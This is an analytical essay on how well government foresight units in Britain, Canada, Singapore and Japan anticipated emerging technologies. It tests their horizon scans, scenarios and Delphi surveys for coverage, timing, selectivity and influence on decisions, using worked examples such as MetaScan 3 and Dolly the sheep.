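# The track record of government horizon scanning and scenario planning on emerging technologies

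## What government foresight units do and how to judge their record

A government foresight unit is a standing team of officials who study possible futures to inform policy. These teams search for early signs of change, ask experts when new technologies will arrive, write accounts of how the world might look in ten or thirty years, and check current policies against them. Emerging technology has been a main subject from the beginning. Japan's government has surveyed scientists about future inventions since around 1970, and Britain's programme started in 1994 under the name Technology Foresight. The teams can be small. Singapore staffed its Centre for Strategic Futures with ten people, according to GovInsider's *Revealed*, and the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, has put the yearly budget of Policy Horizons Canada at $3.8 million.

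Whether governments should rely on this work depends on whether the units anticipated later events and whether anyone with power acted on what they wrote.

### From signal to decision

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for British officials, groups the main foresight methods by whether they help officials work out what is changing, what that means for the future, or what to do now.

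Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of change that could matter to policy. Practitioners call an early, ambiguous sign a weak signal. In the manual's method, each member of a scanning group writes one short note a week about something new and why it might matter, so ten people produce about sixty notes in six weeks. Workshop participants then place the developments on a grid of likelihood against impact and pick perhaps four to eight for a report.

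In a Delphi survey, organisers send experts a questionnaire in two or more rounds and show them the group's earlier answers each time. The answers are anonymous, which is meant to reduce bias. The British manual recommends a panel of 12 to 16 people who name issues and then rank them. Japan's national surveys are far larger and ask experts to predict the year each technology will arrive, which is easier to check afterwards. Repeating the questions brings the answers closer together, though a panel can still converge on the wrong year. When Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, put questions to the same Japanese experts again, the spread of answers narrowed to about five years on roughly half the topics. Where the median date changed, it tended to move two or three years later.

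A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, given without a probability. To build a set, participants list the forces driving change and sort them by importance and certainty. They choose two critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important and hard to predict, as axes and describe the world in each of the four quadrants. For a project on how British society might change by 2050, the Government Office for Science used economic growth and technological progress as one axis and social cohesion and trust in institutions as the other. One of the four scenarios was called "Atomised Society".

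Stress-testing applies scenarios to present policy by checking how the policy would perform in each one. Small groups each take one scenario, imagine living in it, and judge whether each policy option is robust, redundant or in need of modification. Officials can then adopt options that work in every scenario, rework those that work in none, and keep the rest as contingency plans. The workshop takes about two hours. Britain's Environment Agency and environment ministry ran one on environmental monitoring, using four scenarios about the future of wireless networks.

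Each of these methods builds on the one before. A weak signal becomes a driver of change, uncertain drivers become the axes for a set of scenarios, and officials use the scenarios to judge a policy. A development that nobody noticed at the start has few chances to be added later. Officials who are short of time also skip steps. The manual includes a one-day route in which a team tests its policy against scenarios that others wrote earlier, so anything missing from those scenarios is also missing from the test.

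### The British, Canadian, Singaporean and Japanese bodies

The British programme began with fifteen panels, each covering a sector of the economy such as chemicals or transport. *Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), a review for members of Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, counted over 360 recommendations from the panels and put the cost in staff time and consultancy at more than £6 million. According to Kooperation International's *Foresight Programm der britischen Regierung*, the programme later switched to two-year studies of single large issues, looking 20 to 80 years ahead. Each project needed a lead department whose minister agreed to chair a group of senior decision-makers, according to Civil Service College's *Mainstreaming the Praxis of Foresight*. The programme is now part of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which *Futures, Foresight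 and Emerging Technologies* says also trains civil servants and runs a technology scanning service.

Policy Horizons Canada grew out of a research secretariat that the Canadian government set up in 1996 in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. It became a foresight centre in 2010, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a set of case studies that GO-Science commissioned. It now reports through the employment department. A committee made up mostly of deputy ministers, the top civil servants in each department, oversees it. The unit does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions, according to its *About Us* page.

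Singapore's futures work started as an experiment in the defence ministry in the late 1980s. A Scenario Planning Office opened in the Prime Minister's Office in 1995, and in 2009 the government created the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) to look at possible blind spots and try new methods, according to the CSF's *Who We Are*. Peter Ho, the former head of the civil service who founded the CSF, told GovInsider that it was a response to a series of shocks, including the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the discovery of a terrorist network in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. GovInsider calls all three unforeseen, and they all came after the Scenario Planning Office opened.

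Japan published its first national Delphi survey in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the survey since the fifth round in 1992 (Cuhls 2016). For the eleventh round, 74 experts drew up 702 topics and 5,352 people answered. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) reports respondents' views on each topic's importance, Japan's competitiveness, when the technology would exist, and when society would use it. The results serve as input to the government's five-year science plans. NISTEP published the Delphi part of the twelfth round in May 2025, according to 黒木 (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査* ("The 12th Science and Technology Foresight").

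### Is accuracy a fair test?

Many practitioners object to having their work judged on accuracy. *Thinking About the Future*, an essay from Singapore's Civil Service College, says that officials who try to get precise predictions are "pursuing the wrong aim". Quoting Pierre Wack, who worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, it says the aim should be to make people reorganise their mental models of reality.

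There is a serious argument against judging foresight work as forecasting. Forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system keeps working the same way. Over decades the system changes, so the models are least reliable over the long periods for which governments have nothing better to go on. The OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation's *Futures and Foresight* adds that a culture of planning by forecast leaves good foresight work underused. Scenarios also come in sets that contradict one another, so if four are scored as forecasts, at least three must be wrong. And if a government heeds a warning, the predicted harm may never happen, and a simple tally would wrongly count the warning as a mistake.

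On this view, foresight work is meant to change the officials who take part in it. Monteiro and Dal Borgo, in *Supporting decision making with strategic foresight*, a working paper for the OECD, list eight functions that foresight performs for decision-makers, which include exposing hidden biases, trying out options and building skills, but not forecasting correctly. *Conversations for the Future*, a Singaporean government publication, credits scenario planning with revealing hidden assumptions and giving policymakers a common vocabulary. Professional futurists have proposed ways to evaluate their work that fit this view. Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024), in *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, suggest asking whether the method suited its purpose, whether the process included enough different people, and whether the participants' thinking changed.

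This is a good argument against grading a scenario like a weather forecast, but the units still have to anticipate something. If a scan omits what later happens, or all four scenarios exclude it, some policies will still pass the stress test, and officials will come away more confident than they should be. Ho conceded part of this point in *What are the odds?* (2014), telling the Brunswick Review that scenario planning "can only describe a future based on what you know of the present".

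The methods also contain more prediction than the slogan suggests. A scanning workshop makes a rough forecast when it places a development on a likelihood scale, and so does a group that labels a driver certain and tells ministers to act on it now. Japanese-style Delphi surveys are outright forecasts. NISTEP, summarising its eleventh round, predicted that society would be using about 90% of the topics by 2035. The Government Office for Science makes a factual claim that can be checked against the record when it tells civil servants, in *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025), that futures work helps them notice trends and surprises "earlier, giving us more time to respond".

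Leaving a technology off a priority list can itself do harm when funding depends on the list. Britain tied some research funds to the priorities of its 1990s foresight panels, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that being left off those lists, as nanotechnology was, appeared to be a "fatal handicap" in competing for support.

Practitioners also respond that people who regularly rehearse disruption might cope better even with a disruption that nobody rehearsed. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how officials behave under pressure, so it should be tested against their decisions rather than their feedback on workshops.

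### Coverage, timing, selectivity and use

A fair examination can therefore leave exact forecasts aside and put four more modest questions to any piece of foresight.

Coverage is whether the unit named the development before it happened, in terms that a reader at the time would have understood. A set of scenarios meets this test if at least one of them included the development. Timing is whether the date was roughly right. The Japanese surveys give years, so they are simple to check. A scan gives a range at best, so the practical test is whether the warning came early enough to allow a decision, but not so early that people had forgotten it by the time it mattered. Scenarios usually give only a distant horizon, so timing is of little use in judging them.

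A unit can achieve high coverage by listing everything, so its selectivity should also be measured by counting false alarms, meaning flagged developments that turned out not to matter in the period considered. The count should include only what reached policymakers. GO-Science tells its scanners to include ideas that seem irrelevant at first, so many of the sixty raw notes are expected to come to nothing, and only the four to eight items in the final report should count. Even a false alarm in the final report is not necessarily an error. If a unit flags ten dangers and each has a one-in-ten chance of occurring, on average nine will not occur, and the unit will still have judged well. But if a warning has no stated probability, nobody can tell whether the unit correctly judged the event to be unlikely but possible or overestimated the danger.

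The test of use is whether foresight changed a decision. Monteiro and Dal Borgo call the distance between foresight and policy action the "impact gap", which suggests that foresight often fails this test. Use is separate from the other three tests because a government can ignore a good warning or act on a wrong one.

### Three ways to misjudge the record

Foresight units and their admirers remember the successes. A unit that has flagged two hundred developments can publicize its best ten, and readers won't notice that the rest are missing. Hindsight also makes the record look better, because once an event has occurred, scattered signs that looked like noise seem to have pointed to it all along. The Civil Service College essay lists this "retrospective coherence" among the problems governments face in preparing for surprises. Evaluators can correct for both problems by checking every item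 on the unit's complete list as it stood on the day of publication, then counting how many important events on a list drawn up by someone else the unit had named.

Vague wording is harder to guard against, since it lets almost any outcome count as a success. In Britain's Delphi survey of the 1990s, one item described handwriting recognition with word accuracy "better than 99%", which a laboratory can check. Another described "widespread use" of intelligent road crossings, and two honest judges could disagree about whether that had happened. The Japanese topics of 2019 vary in the same way, from a battery that stores at least one kilowatt-hour per kilogram to a "social consensus" on the relationship between machines and human beings. Scenarios are looser still. The Government Office for Science tells its readers that some elements of their scenarios will happen and some will not, which would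 be true whatever happened. In a two-by-two matrix, the quadrants run from high to low on both axes, so together they cover every combination of the two factors and the real world is bound to land in one. A unit should get credit for covering the outcome only if the text inside that quadrant described something specific that then occurred.

The last trap, and the one that most often spoils the evidence, lies in judging whether foresight changed a decision. That requires knowing what the government would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Britain's Office of Science and Technology, which ran the 1994 programme, claimed great influence over the research councils, which distribute public research money. As evidence, it cited the large share of their budgets that matched foresight priorities. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology judged that this "would probably have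 happened anyway" and that the real effects were at the margins. GO-Science now warns officials that such effects will be hard to prove afterwards.

Evidence of satisfaction is easier to collect than evidence of use. Policy Horizons Canada gauges its influence by what its steering committee and departmental users think of its work and how much of it they request. The School of International Futures, whose mission is to promote foresight, gave Canada its top rating for impact in a case study that identifies no decision that foresight changed. Demand does show that officials find the work worth their time. Better evidence of use would be a dated record of what a department planned before the exercise and what it did afterwards, and a check on whether other advisers were already urging the same change.

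## Horizon scanning: what technology scans caught and missed

Horizon scanning is the easiest part of foresight to check, because every published scan is a dated list. In the early 2010s, British and Canadian officials published long lists of technologies they thought would matter over the next 10 to 20 years, and most of that time has passed. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2019) describes scanning as a first step that involves no debate or strategy, so coverage and selectivity are the best tests of it.

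### From thousands of signals to a short list

The UK Government Office for Science held interviews and workshops with 180 people from industry, research and other organisations for *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2010), the first of three general technology reviews, which identified 53 technologies. For the refreshed edition, *Technology and Innovation Futures* (2012), it asked 41 academics and industry experts about the same 53 technologies and sent survey questions to the original contributors. *Technology and Innovation Futures 2017* (2017) used a much wider range of sources: over 1,000 responses to an online survey, data on 20,000 patents, records of research grants, around 100 articles and seven roundtables with more than 80 experts.

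A scan's sources limit what it can find. Experts know their own fields well but may miss developments in obscure neighbouring ones, and people who helped write a list are likely to think it still holds. Patents and articles add breadth, but they record work that researchers have already done. Policy Horizons Canada interviewed over 90 experts for *MetaScan 3* (2014), its study of emerging technologies. Of the 28 people the study lists under biotechnology, at least 20 worked for the federal government. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* recommends less conventional sources, including crowd forecasts and generative AI.

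The scanners then collect signals and reduce each one to a short entry, so the reader can no longer tell how good the evidence was. The 2012 British entry on synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems on engineering principles, includes a forecast that the market would reach $16.7 billion by 2018, which came from a press release about a market research report. The same review calls the tissue-engineered windpipe a successful treatment, and Policy Horizons listed windpipes among the organs that doctors could already regrow. The short entries left no room to say that the claim rested on a handful of patients. Several patients who received artificial windpipes seeded with stem cells later died, and in 2023 a Swedish appeals court found the surgeon who had pioneered the operations guilty of gross assault.

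Scans then filter their candidates, and the criteria affect which kinds of technology remain. The British team of 2010 chose technologies based on Britain's comparative advantage, its future needs or the size of the market. Those criteria suit a report about economic growth, but they would tend to exclude a dangerous technology with no British industry behind it. The entries mention some dangers, such as engineered pathogens and the hacking of brain implants, but only for technologies already selected for their economic promise. More recently, Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, narrowed a list of over 1,000 technologies to the 50 it published. According to UK Research and Innovation, its parent body, the agency used 35 metrics and looked for strong markets, potential to disrupt and "positive societal impact". A technology whose main effect would be harmful fits those criteria poorly,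 even if it might be important to a government.

Scanners usually group the remaining technologies under broader headings to rank them. The British team sorted its 53 technologies into 28 clusters, drew seven cross-cutting areas from them, and called three of the seven potentially transformative. A department learns less about what to prepare for as the headings get broader. Ranking by consensus also hides disagreement. If one expert thinks a technology will be enormous and nine have barely heard of it, its average score will be low, even though that split might be an early sign of something important.

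The write-up then omits much of what a later reader would need to check the scan. Experts in a workshop can say how likely something is and when they expect it, but in the published text this often becomes "may" or "could". Policy Horizons Canada's *Health Technologies*, a chart that a consultancy made for the unit, shows that more precision was possible. It gives a best estimate of when technologies would mature and a range around it. Most claims in MetaScan 3 have no probability and no date beyond the study's general horizon of 10 to 15 years.

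Horizon scanning is now common. The OECD's 2026 working paper *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises carried out between 2020 and 2025 by government units, international bodies and others. *Scan of scans*, by the German institute Fraunhofer ISI, contributed to the paper and synthesises 64 publicly available scans. The OECD found that practices vary widely, that scanners increasingly use AI to process signals, and that early signs are hard to interpret. It calls for "robust standards", but its summary of the findings does not mention scanners checking their past results, which would be the obvious basis for such standards. The technologies it highlights are advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, all of which British officials had covered by 2012.

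Self-checking seems to be rare in foresight generally. *Foresight State of Play*, a paper written for an exchange between national governments, warns that the evidence on foresight's effects comes from self-assessments and qualitative reviews "rather than full scientific evaluations".

### Hits, misses and the length of the list

Suppose scanners start with 200 candidate technologies, of which 20 will turn out to matter. They flag 60, including 16 of the 20. They have found 80% of the technologies that matter, but only 16 of their 60 flags (27%) are right, and the other 44 are false alarms. A unit that wants to advertise its record will quote the 80%.

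The scanners can raise the first figure simply by flagging more candidates. In the table below, they rank the candidates sensibly but imperfectly, then choose how far down the list to flag.

| Technologies flagged | Important ones caught | Share of important ones caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| 60 | 16 | 80% | 27% |
| 100 | 18 | 90% | 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 100% | 10% |

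Raising the number of flags from 60 to 100 catches two more important technologies but adds 38 false alarms. Flagging 60 of the 200 technologies at random would catch six important ones on average, so the scanners, who caught 16, did much better than chance.

The best length for a list depends on how its flags will be used. If an analyst spends a week on each one, 60 flags take more than a year, and 44 of those weeks go to things that did not matter. That could still be worthwhile if one of the 16 hits is a new weapon or a vaccine. A minister with only an hour needs the list of 20, which will miss more than half of the developments that matter.

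The hit rate also depends on which technologies were listed as candidates. If the original list of 200 left out five other important technologies, the scanners caught 16 of 25, or 64%. Someone who audits only the listed candidates will not notice the omissions.

### Testing an early warning system like a medical test

Britain's health service has used a unit called the National Horizon Scanning Centre to warn it about new drugs, devices and procedures. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) evaluated the centre's predictions as if they were the results of a diagnostic test. Three to five years after the centre predicted which technologies would have a large impact, the researchers asked experts what the impact had been. They described this as the first quantitative evaluation of such a system's accuracy.

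The centre correctly predicted 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter (sensitivity) and correctly dismissed 73% of those that did not (specificity). Its predictions of a large impact were right 14% of the time (positive predictive value), and its predictions of little impact were right 98% of the time (negative predictive value).

Working back from these percentages and their margins of error suggests a sample of about 118 technologies, of which only seven were important. The centre would have flagged about 35, including five of the seven important ones. With so few important cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 36% to 92%, which means the centre might have been missing most important technologies or catching nearly all of them.

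On these numbers, someone who predicted that no technology would ever matter would have been right 94% of the time, so the 98% is only a small improvement. The 14% is more impressive, because a technology picked at random had only about a 6% chance of mattering, and a flag from the centre more than doubled that chance. The flags are useful for deciding what to examine next, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to spend much money on any single technology.

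The researchers called the accuracy acceptable but gave two reasons for caution. Expert opinion is an imperfect measure of what happened. The centre also existed partly to help the health service control how quickly new technologies spread, so some of its warnings may look like false alarms only because the health service acted on them.

General technology scanners have a harder job than health scanners. New drugs must go through years of trials and licensing, which gives health scanners a fairly complete list of candidates, and the centre predicted no more than five years ahead. If a specialist unit with these advantages was right about one flag in seven, a general scan covering the next 20 years will probably do no better.

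### The British reviews of 2010, 2012 and 2017

The British reviews did very well on coverage. Their 53 headings include solar and wind power, advanced batteries, cloud computing, 3D printing, stem cells, synthetic biology and brain-computer interfaces. But the headings are broad enough to take in a large part of modern technology, so any major development would probably have fallen under at least one of them. The more informative test is which technologies officials picked from the list and what they predicted.

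The 2010 team singled out three changes as potentially transformative. The first was manufacturing on demand, in which local workshops would make customised goods with 3D printers. The team thought Britain "could lead a 21st-century manufacturing revolution". Manufacturers now print aircraft parts, dental devices and hearing aids, but 3D printing still accounts for well under 1% of world manufacturing. The second was smart infrastructure, meaning electricity grids and other networks full of sensors. This has partly arrived, and by 2025 about two-thirds of Britain's household energy meters were smart. The third was a "web of data" that would add structure and meaning to online information. Search engines and specialists use such structured data, but it did not become the second internet revolution the team described.

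Specific claims in the 2012 edition also had mixed results. It reported that Toyota and Daimler would sell hydrogen fuel-cell cars from 2015 and that costs could be competitive by 2025. Toyota began on time, but fewer than 20,000 hydrogen cars were sold worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 17 million battery and plug-in hybrid cars. The review also repeated a European forecast that health spending would rise from 9% of GDP to around 16% by 2020. The actual figure for the European Union was about 11%, even with the pandemic that year.

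On quantum computing, officials wrote that a commercial system would need hundreds of quantum bits, its basic units. IBM passed 1,000 in 2023 without making quantum computers generally useful, because today's quantum bits make too many errors. The review was more careful about timing, and its judgement still looks sensible. It cited estimates that a full-scale machine would not arrive before 2035 and said that one might never work.

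The entry on nuclear fusion gives no date, so officials could list fusion as promising in every edition without ever being wrong. It describes the problem of achieving the conditions for fusion as "largely solved", with the remaining work in materials and engineering. Ten years later, in December 2022, an American laboratory for the first time got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel. ITER, the international reactor in France that the review forecast would provide the evidence for a power plant, is now scheduled to start full fusion operations in 2039. The entry also keeps "cold fusion", which most physicists had long since rejected, as a "potential wild card".

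When British officials reviewed their own 2010 list in 2012, they found that contributors still believed in most of it. They called this "hardly surprising" but said that it reinforced the robustness of their approach. Agreement after two years, partly among the same people, shows that opinion was stable but is not evidence that it was correct, so the review could not have revealed much failure.

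In 2015 the government's scanning team set out to check which technologies were progressing as predicted and which had stalled. *Government reviews the potential benefits offered by emerging technologies* (Cabinet Office, 2015) names cloud computing and big data as technologies from the earlier reports that had become familiar, and fusion as one that had not broken through. It gives outcomes for three technologies from a list of 53. Cloud computing and big data were already in commercial use when the 2012 edition came out. That edition's entry on cloud computing names Amazon as the largest public provider, and its entry on data analysis describes how Wal-Mart and Tesco were using their customers' records.

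The next review appeared in 2017. Its passage on progress since 2012 listed only advances, including drones, trials of driverless vehicles and small satellites. The Government Office for Science also credited the 2012 edition with identifying the technologies that ministers later called the "Eight Great Technologies" and funded. Satellites are one of the eight, but none of the 53 entries in the 2012 edition is about them. This may be loose drafting, but it shows how easily people can later credit a scan with successes it did not have.

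In the 2017 edition, officials reported that they had found no new technological domains and admitted that "we often cannot predict which application" of a technology will have a defining impact. Their examples were CRISPR, a cheap and accurate method of editing genes, and distributed ledgers, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. The 2012 entries on genomics and synthetic biology do not mention CRISPR, although its inventors had published their method that June.

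Officials argued that this did not matter much, because government should support the underlying science and leave private companies to pick winning applications. That is reasonable for research funding. If a government had paid for good genetics laboratories in 2012, its scientists could have taken up CRISPR as soon as it appeared. The argument is much weaker for regulation, because regulators need to know about the application, and the scans were weakest on applications. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. A regulator who had read six years earlier that genomics was promising would have been no better prepared.

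Later editions can correct such omissions. The 2017 review described CRISPR and mentioned the prospect of curing sickle cell anaemia, more than six years before Britain became the first country to approve a CRISPR treatment for the disease in November 2023. This was a good call, though CRISPR was already famous by 2017.

### Checking Canada's MetaScan 3

MetaScan 3 came out of a foresight study in 2013 and looked 10 to 15 years ahead, to 2023–2028. It described its aim as exploring plausible futures rather than predicting, but it made many claims specific enough to check. The table covers 14 of them, leaving aside those about AI. Each verdict is a judgement based on the public record, and other judges might change one or two.

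| What Policy Horizons expected | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and wind may be the cheapest new source of electricity in many places within 15 years | Happened | They became the cheapest new supply in most of the world several years early |
| Batteries will become much cheaper and better | Happened | Prices of battery packs fell by more than 80% between 2013 and 2024 |
| Small military drones will become cheaper and far more widely available | Happened | Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used them in enormous numbers |
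| The internet of things will fill homes with connected sensors | Happened | The world has well over 15 billion connected devices, many of them in homes |
| Electric cars will reach the same purchase price as petrol cars as battery production rises twentyfold | Partly | Many models in China have; most in North America had not by 2025, though battery production rose far more than twentyfold |
| 3D printing will soon make clothes and many consumer goods, and change where factories are | Partly | It is established for specialised parts, with little effect on the location of industry |
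| Builders will print houses | Partly | Small developments exist, including one of 100 houses in Texas |
| Brain-computer interfaces will help people who have lost movement to communicate | Partly | Implants let some paralysed people type or speak, mostly in clinical trials |
| A widespread device costing under $1,000 could sequence a person's genome | Partly | Laboratories do it for a few hundred dollars; few people own a sequencer |
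| Modified algae could produce diesel and ethanol for $0.30 a litre | Did not happen | No company sells algae fuel on a large scale, and ExxonMobil gave up its programme around the start of 2023 |
| Kidneys, livers and hearts may join the list of organs that doctors can regrow within a decade | Did not happen | Patients still depend on donors, and over 100,000 Americans are waiting |
| Manufacturers could grow their own raw materials and bypass primary producers | Did not happen | Such materials remain niche products |
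| Smart devices will routinely locate people to within 10 centimetres | Did not happen | Ordinary phones are accurate to a few metres outdoors |
| Electrical brain stimulation could give some healthy users a competitive advantage | Did not happen | Headsets are a niche product, and studies disagree about whether they work |

Four of the 14 developments happened fully, five happened partly and five did not happen. The realisation rate, which counts both full and partial cases, is 64%, but only 29% happened fully. The rate might differ for the many claims in the study that are too vague to check, and a few verdicts could change before 2028.

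The successes on energy deserve credit because many official energy forecasters were badly underestimating solar power in the early 2010s. Policy Horizons told the Canadian government that renewable energy with battery storage might outcompete conventional power, which mattered because Canada exports oil and gas.

The study was less reliable about how this would happen. It expected solar power to improve "due largely to nanotechnology", through designs that would raise the performance of cells by 200 to 300% and printing cells on plastic. Most of the fall in cost instead came from making ordinary silicon panels on a huge scale, mainly in China. A government that invested in printed plastic cells because of the study would have backed the wrong technology, even though it was right about the future of solar power. British officials came closer in 2012, when they wrote that solar research should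 pay more attention to manufacturing.

Policy Horizons was least successful with synthetic biology, the technology it emphasised most. It said the field had "the greatest potential for surprise" and warned that Canada's customers might soon grow their own fuel, food and materials. In one of its illustrative stories, a truck driver loses her steel deliveries because the plant has begun to grow "bio-steel" on site. Three of the five failures in the table, on algae, organs and raw materials, come from biology.

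The study compared two projects to show how fast the field was moving. With older genetic engineering, scientists had needed 150 person-years and $25 million to develop a yeast that produces precursors of artemisinin, a malaria drug normally extracted from a plant. With standard genetic parts called biobricks, a laboratory of 12 people had made 12 systems of similar complexity in three months. That was real progress in design, but design was not the only obstacle. The drug company Sanofi began production with the yeast in 2013 and soon stopped because farmers could supply the plant more cheaply. The scanners had good evidence that biologists could make complicated molecules, but they took too little account of whether anyone could sell them at a profit. They made the same mistake with algae fuel. One of the few outsiders interviewed about biotechnology was Drew Endy, a founder of synthetic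 biology. Founders are well placed to judge what their field can do, but they are likely to be optimistic about how soon it will be profitable.

### What was missing

The omissions from MetaScan 3 are harder to excuse than the false alarms. The 2013 study does not mention CRISPR, although scientists had used it to edit human cells by January of that year. It also omits vaccines made from messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a protein. Companies were already developing these vaccines, which became the main Western vaccines against Covid-19. Policy Horizons deserves partial credit for suggesting that synthetic biology might help to produce "just-in-time vaccines", since Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The study also leaves out cryptocurrencies, reusable rockets and the new generation of weight-loss drugs.

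Such a list is easy to draw up with hindsight, but Nobel committees have independently recognized two of its items. The inventors of CRISPR gene editing won a prize in 2020, and two scientists won another in 2023 for the work behind messenger RNA vaccines. None of the five developments was secret in 2013, but they looked much like hundreds of other promising ideas, most of which came to nothing. A scan long enough to include all five would probably have contained many more false alarms.

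MetaScan 3 also omits fusion, but this omission was correct. No power plant runs on fusion, and nothing about it required a decision from the Canadian government between 2013 and 2026. The British list included fusion, so the British scan has better coverage but is less selective than the Canadian one.

GO-Science now organises some of this work around "technology surprise". Its guest article for the British trade association techUK, *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), defines this as a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. A surprise might be a breakthrough, a new application or rapid adoption of an existing technology, or a combination of several technologies. This is a better target than a list of domains. Solar panels and small drones were old inventions that spread faster than most people expected, and CRISPR was a new tool in a field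 already on every list.

Scanners follow weak signals by combining desk research, information from other departments and conversations with outside experts. When an area starts to look important, colleagues write a rapid assessment of the evidence for the departments that have to make decisions. The Government Office for Science was also updating a list of priority technologies in 2022, according to its *Futures, Foresight and Horizon Scanning* blog.

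Rapid assessments could make up for some of the weaknesses of scanning, because a government that notices a development late can still respond well if it understands it quickly. But they don't show that scanners can anticipate surprises. GO-Science's main example is a robotics study for which it consulted over 40 experts. GO-Science says the signals had been "numerous and clear" since late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off a wave of investment. It counts that release as a technology surprise. The article gives no example of a surprise that the team flagged beforehand, and no count of false alarms.

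## Expert surveys that date future technologies

Unlike most horizon scanners, experts who answer a Japanese-style Delphi survey must name the year they expect a technology to arrive. Japan is the only country with an unbroken series of such surveys, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), a NISTEP researcher's review of the first five. Most assessments of the forecasts have examined whether a technology arrived at all, and there is much less evidence on whether it arrived when the experts expected.

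### How a panel produces a year

A committee for each field writes the topics, each a single sentence. In the Japanese surveys, the sentence ends with a set phrase for a stage of progress: scientists explain something, engineers develop it, it comes into practical use, or its use becomes widespread. The choice of stage can change the forecast date by years. In the ninth survey, Yokoo reports, experts expected a drug that stops cancer from spreading through the body to exist by 2023, but did not expect it to be in general use by doctors until 2032.

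Respondents begin by rating their own knowledge of a topic, and those who report none skip it. In the tenth survey, which NISTEP ran in 2014, the remaining respondents could answer that the technology already existed, that it would exist, that it would not, or that they did not know. Only those who said it would exist then picked a year between 2015 and 2050. NISTEP uses the median of those years as the forecast and measures the spread by the years that mark off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

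This procedure calculates the date only from the experts who name a year. Suppose 100 experts answer, 60 pick a year, and the other 40 reply that the technology will never exist or that they don't know. If the median of the 60 answers is 2030, only about 30 of the 100 experts expect the technology by then. NISTEP counts the other replies separately, but a minister who hears only the year will not know about them.

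In the second round, the same people see how the group answered and may change their answers. Suppose nine experts date a technology to 2020, 2022, 2025, 2030, 2030, 2035, 2035, 2040 and 2050. The median is 2030, and the middle half of the answers runs from 2025 to 2035. In the second round, the experts with the three earliest and two latest dates move them towards the median, and the answers become 2025, 2028, 2030, 2030, 2030, 2035, 2035, 2035 and 2040. The median is still 2030, but the middle half now covers five years instead of ten. If the technology arrives in 2020, the group has become more confident in a wrong date, and the one expert who was right has changed their answer.

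Real panels behave much like this, though less dramatically. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of the tenth survey, which covered 932 topics. Respondents kept their original dates in more than 80% of cases. When they changed a date, they moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it. People who had given early dates tended to postpone them by two to five years, and people who had given dates after 2030 often brought them forward by five or ten. About one in ten of those who had answered "don't know" or "will not" later said that the technology would exist. According to its invitation to respondents, NISTEP again planned two rounds in 2024 for the twelfth survey, with about 836 topics and a horizon of 2055.

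### Why agreement is weak evidence

A second round shows experts what their colleagues think but gives them no new facts about the technology. Errors partly cancel out in the median when some experts are too optimistic and others too cautious, but if nearly all of them have misjudged the same obstacle, the second round cannot correct the error and will make it look more certain.

Many respondents seem to have estimated in round numbers. In the first round of the tenth survey, the median forecast for when a technology would exist was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of 931 topics. The most common gap between a technology existing and society using it was five years, and after the second round even more of the spreads were exactly five years wide. Experts were probably thinking "in five or ten years" and "a few years after that". A forecast of 2025 in such a survey should therefore carry a margin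 of several years for rounding alone, apart from any error in the experts' judgment.

In the tenth survey, around 60% of answers came from people who rated their own expertise on the topic as low, and only 10 to 20% from people who rated it as high. The number of respondents fell from 4,309 in the first round to 1,933 in the second. Yokoo and Koshiba found that people who dropped out had answered the first round differently from those who stayed, and that this difference was generally larger than the difference between the two rounds' results. The choice of respondents may therefore matter more than the feedback that distinguishes a Delphi survey from an ordinary questionnaire.

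Repeated surveys show that successive panels can each agree on a date for a technology without it getting any closer. In 1977 experts expected a practical way to prevent the spread of cancer by 1993. In 1987 the forecast was 2002 or 2005, depending on which field's panel answered, and in 1992 it was 2007 or 2011. Each time, the forecast date was roughly 15 to 20 years away. The date for urban traffic control similarly moved from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. An official who had seen only one of these surveys would have had no warning that the dates tended to slip. Researchers can follow a single subject through the whole series, as *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (岸本 and 富澤, 2025) does for artificial intelligence.

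Predicted dates can also be far too late. In NISTEP's sixth survey, published in 1997, experts predicted that scientists would clone livestock from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, in 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts had answered, Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Dolly had been born in July 1996, more than 18 years before the predicted date.

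An earlier panel had done better on a closely related question. In 1971 experts expected a method of producing identical laboratory animals from somatic cells by 2000, and researchers in Hawaii produced the first mouse cloned from an adult cell in 1997. In the years between, failed experiments had persuaded many biologists that nobody could clone a mammal this way. Those failures gave a well-informed expert in 1996 good reason to be pessimistic. But because the whole field had seen the same failures, surveying more of its members could not correct the error.

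Yokoo uses the case to show that a median can hide a minority who foresee a breakthrough. The published range does not help much, because it leaves out the earliest quarter of answers. If 20% of a panel expect a technology within two years and the other 80% expect it in twenty, the median and both ends of the published range will be twenty years.

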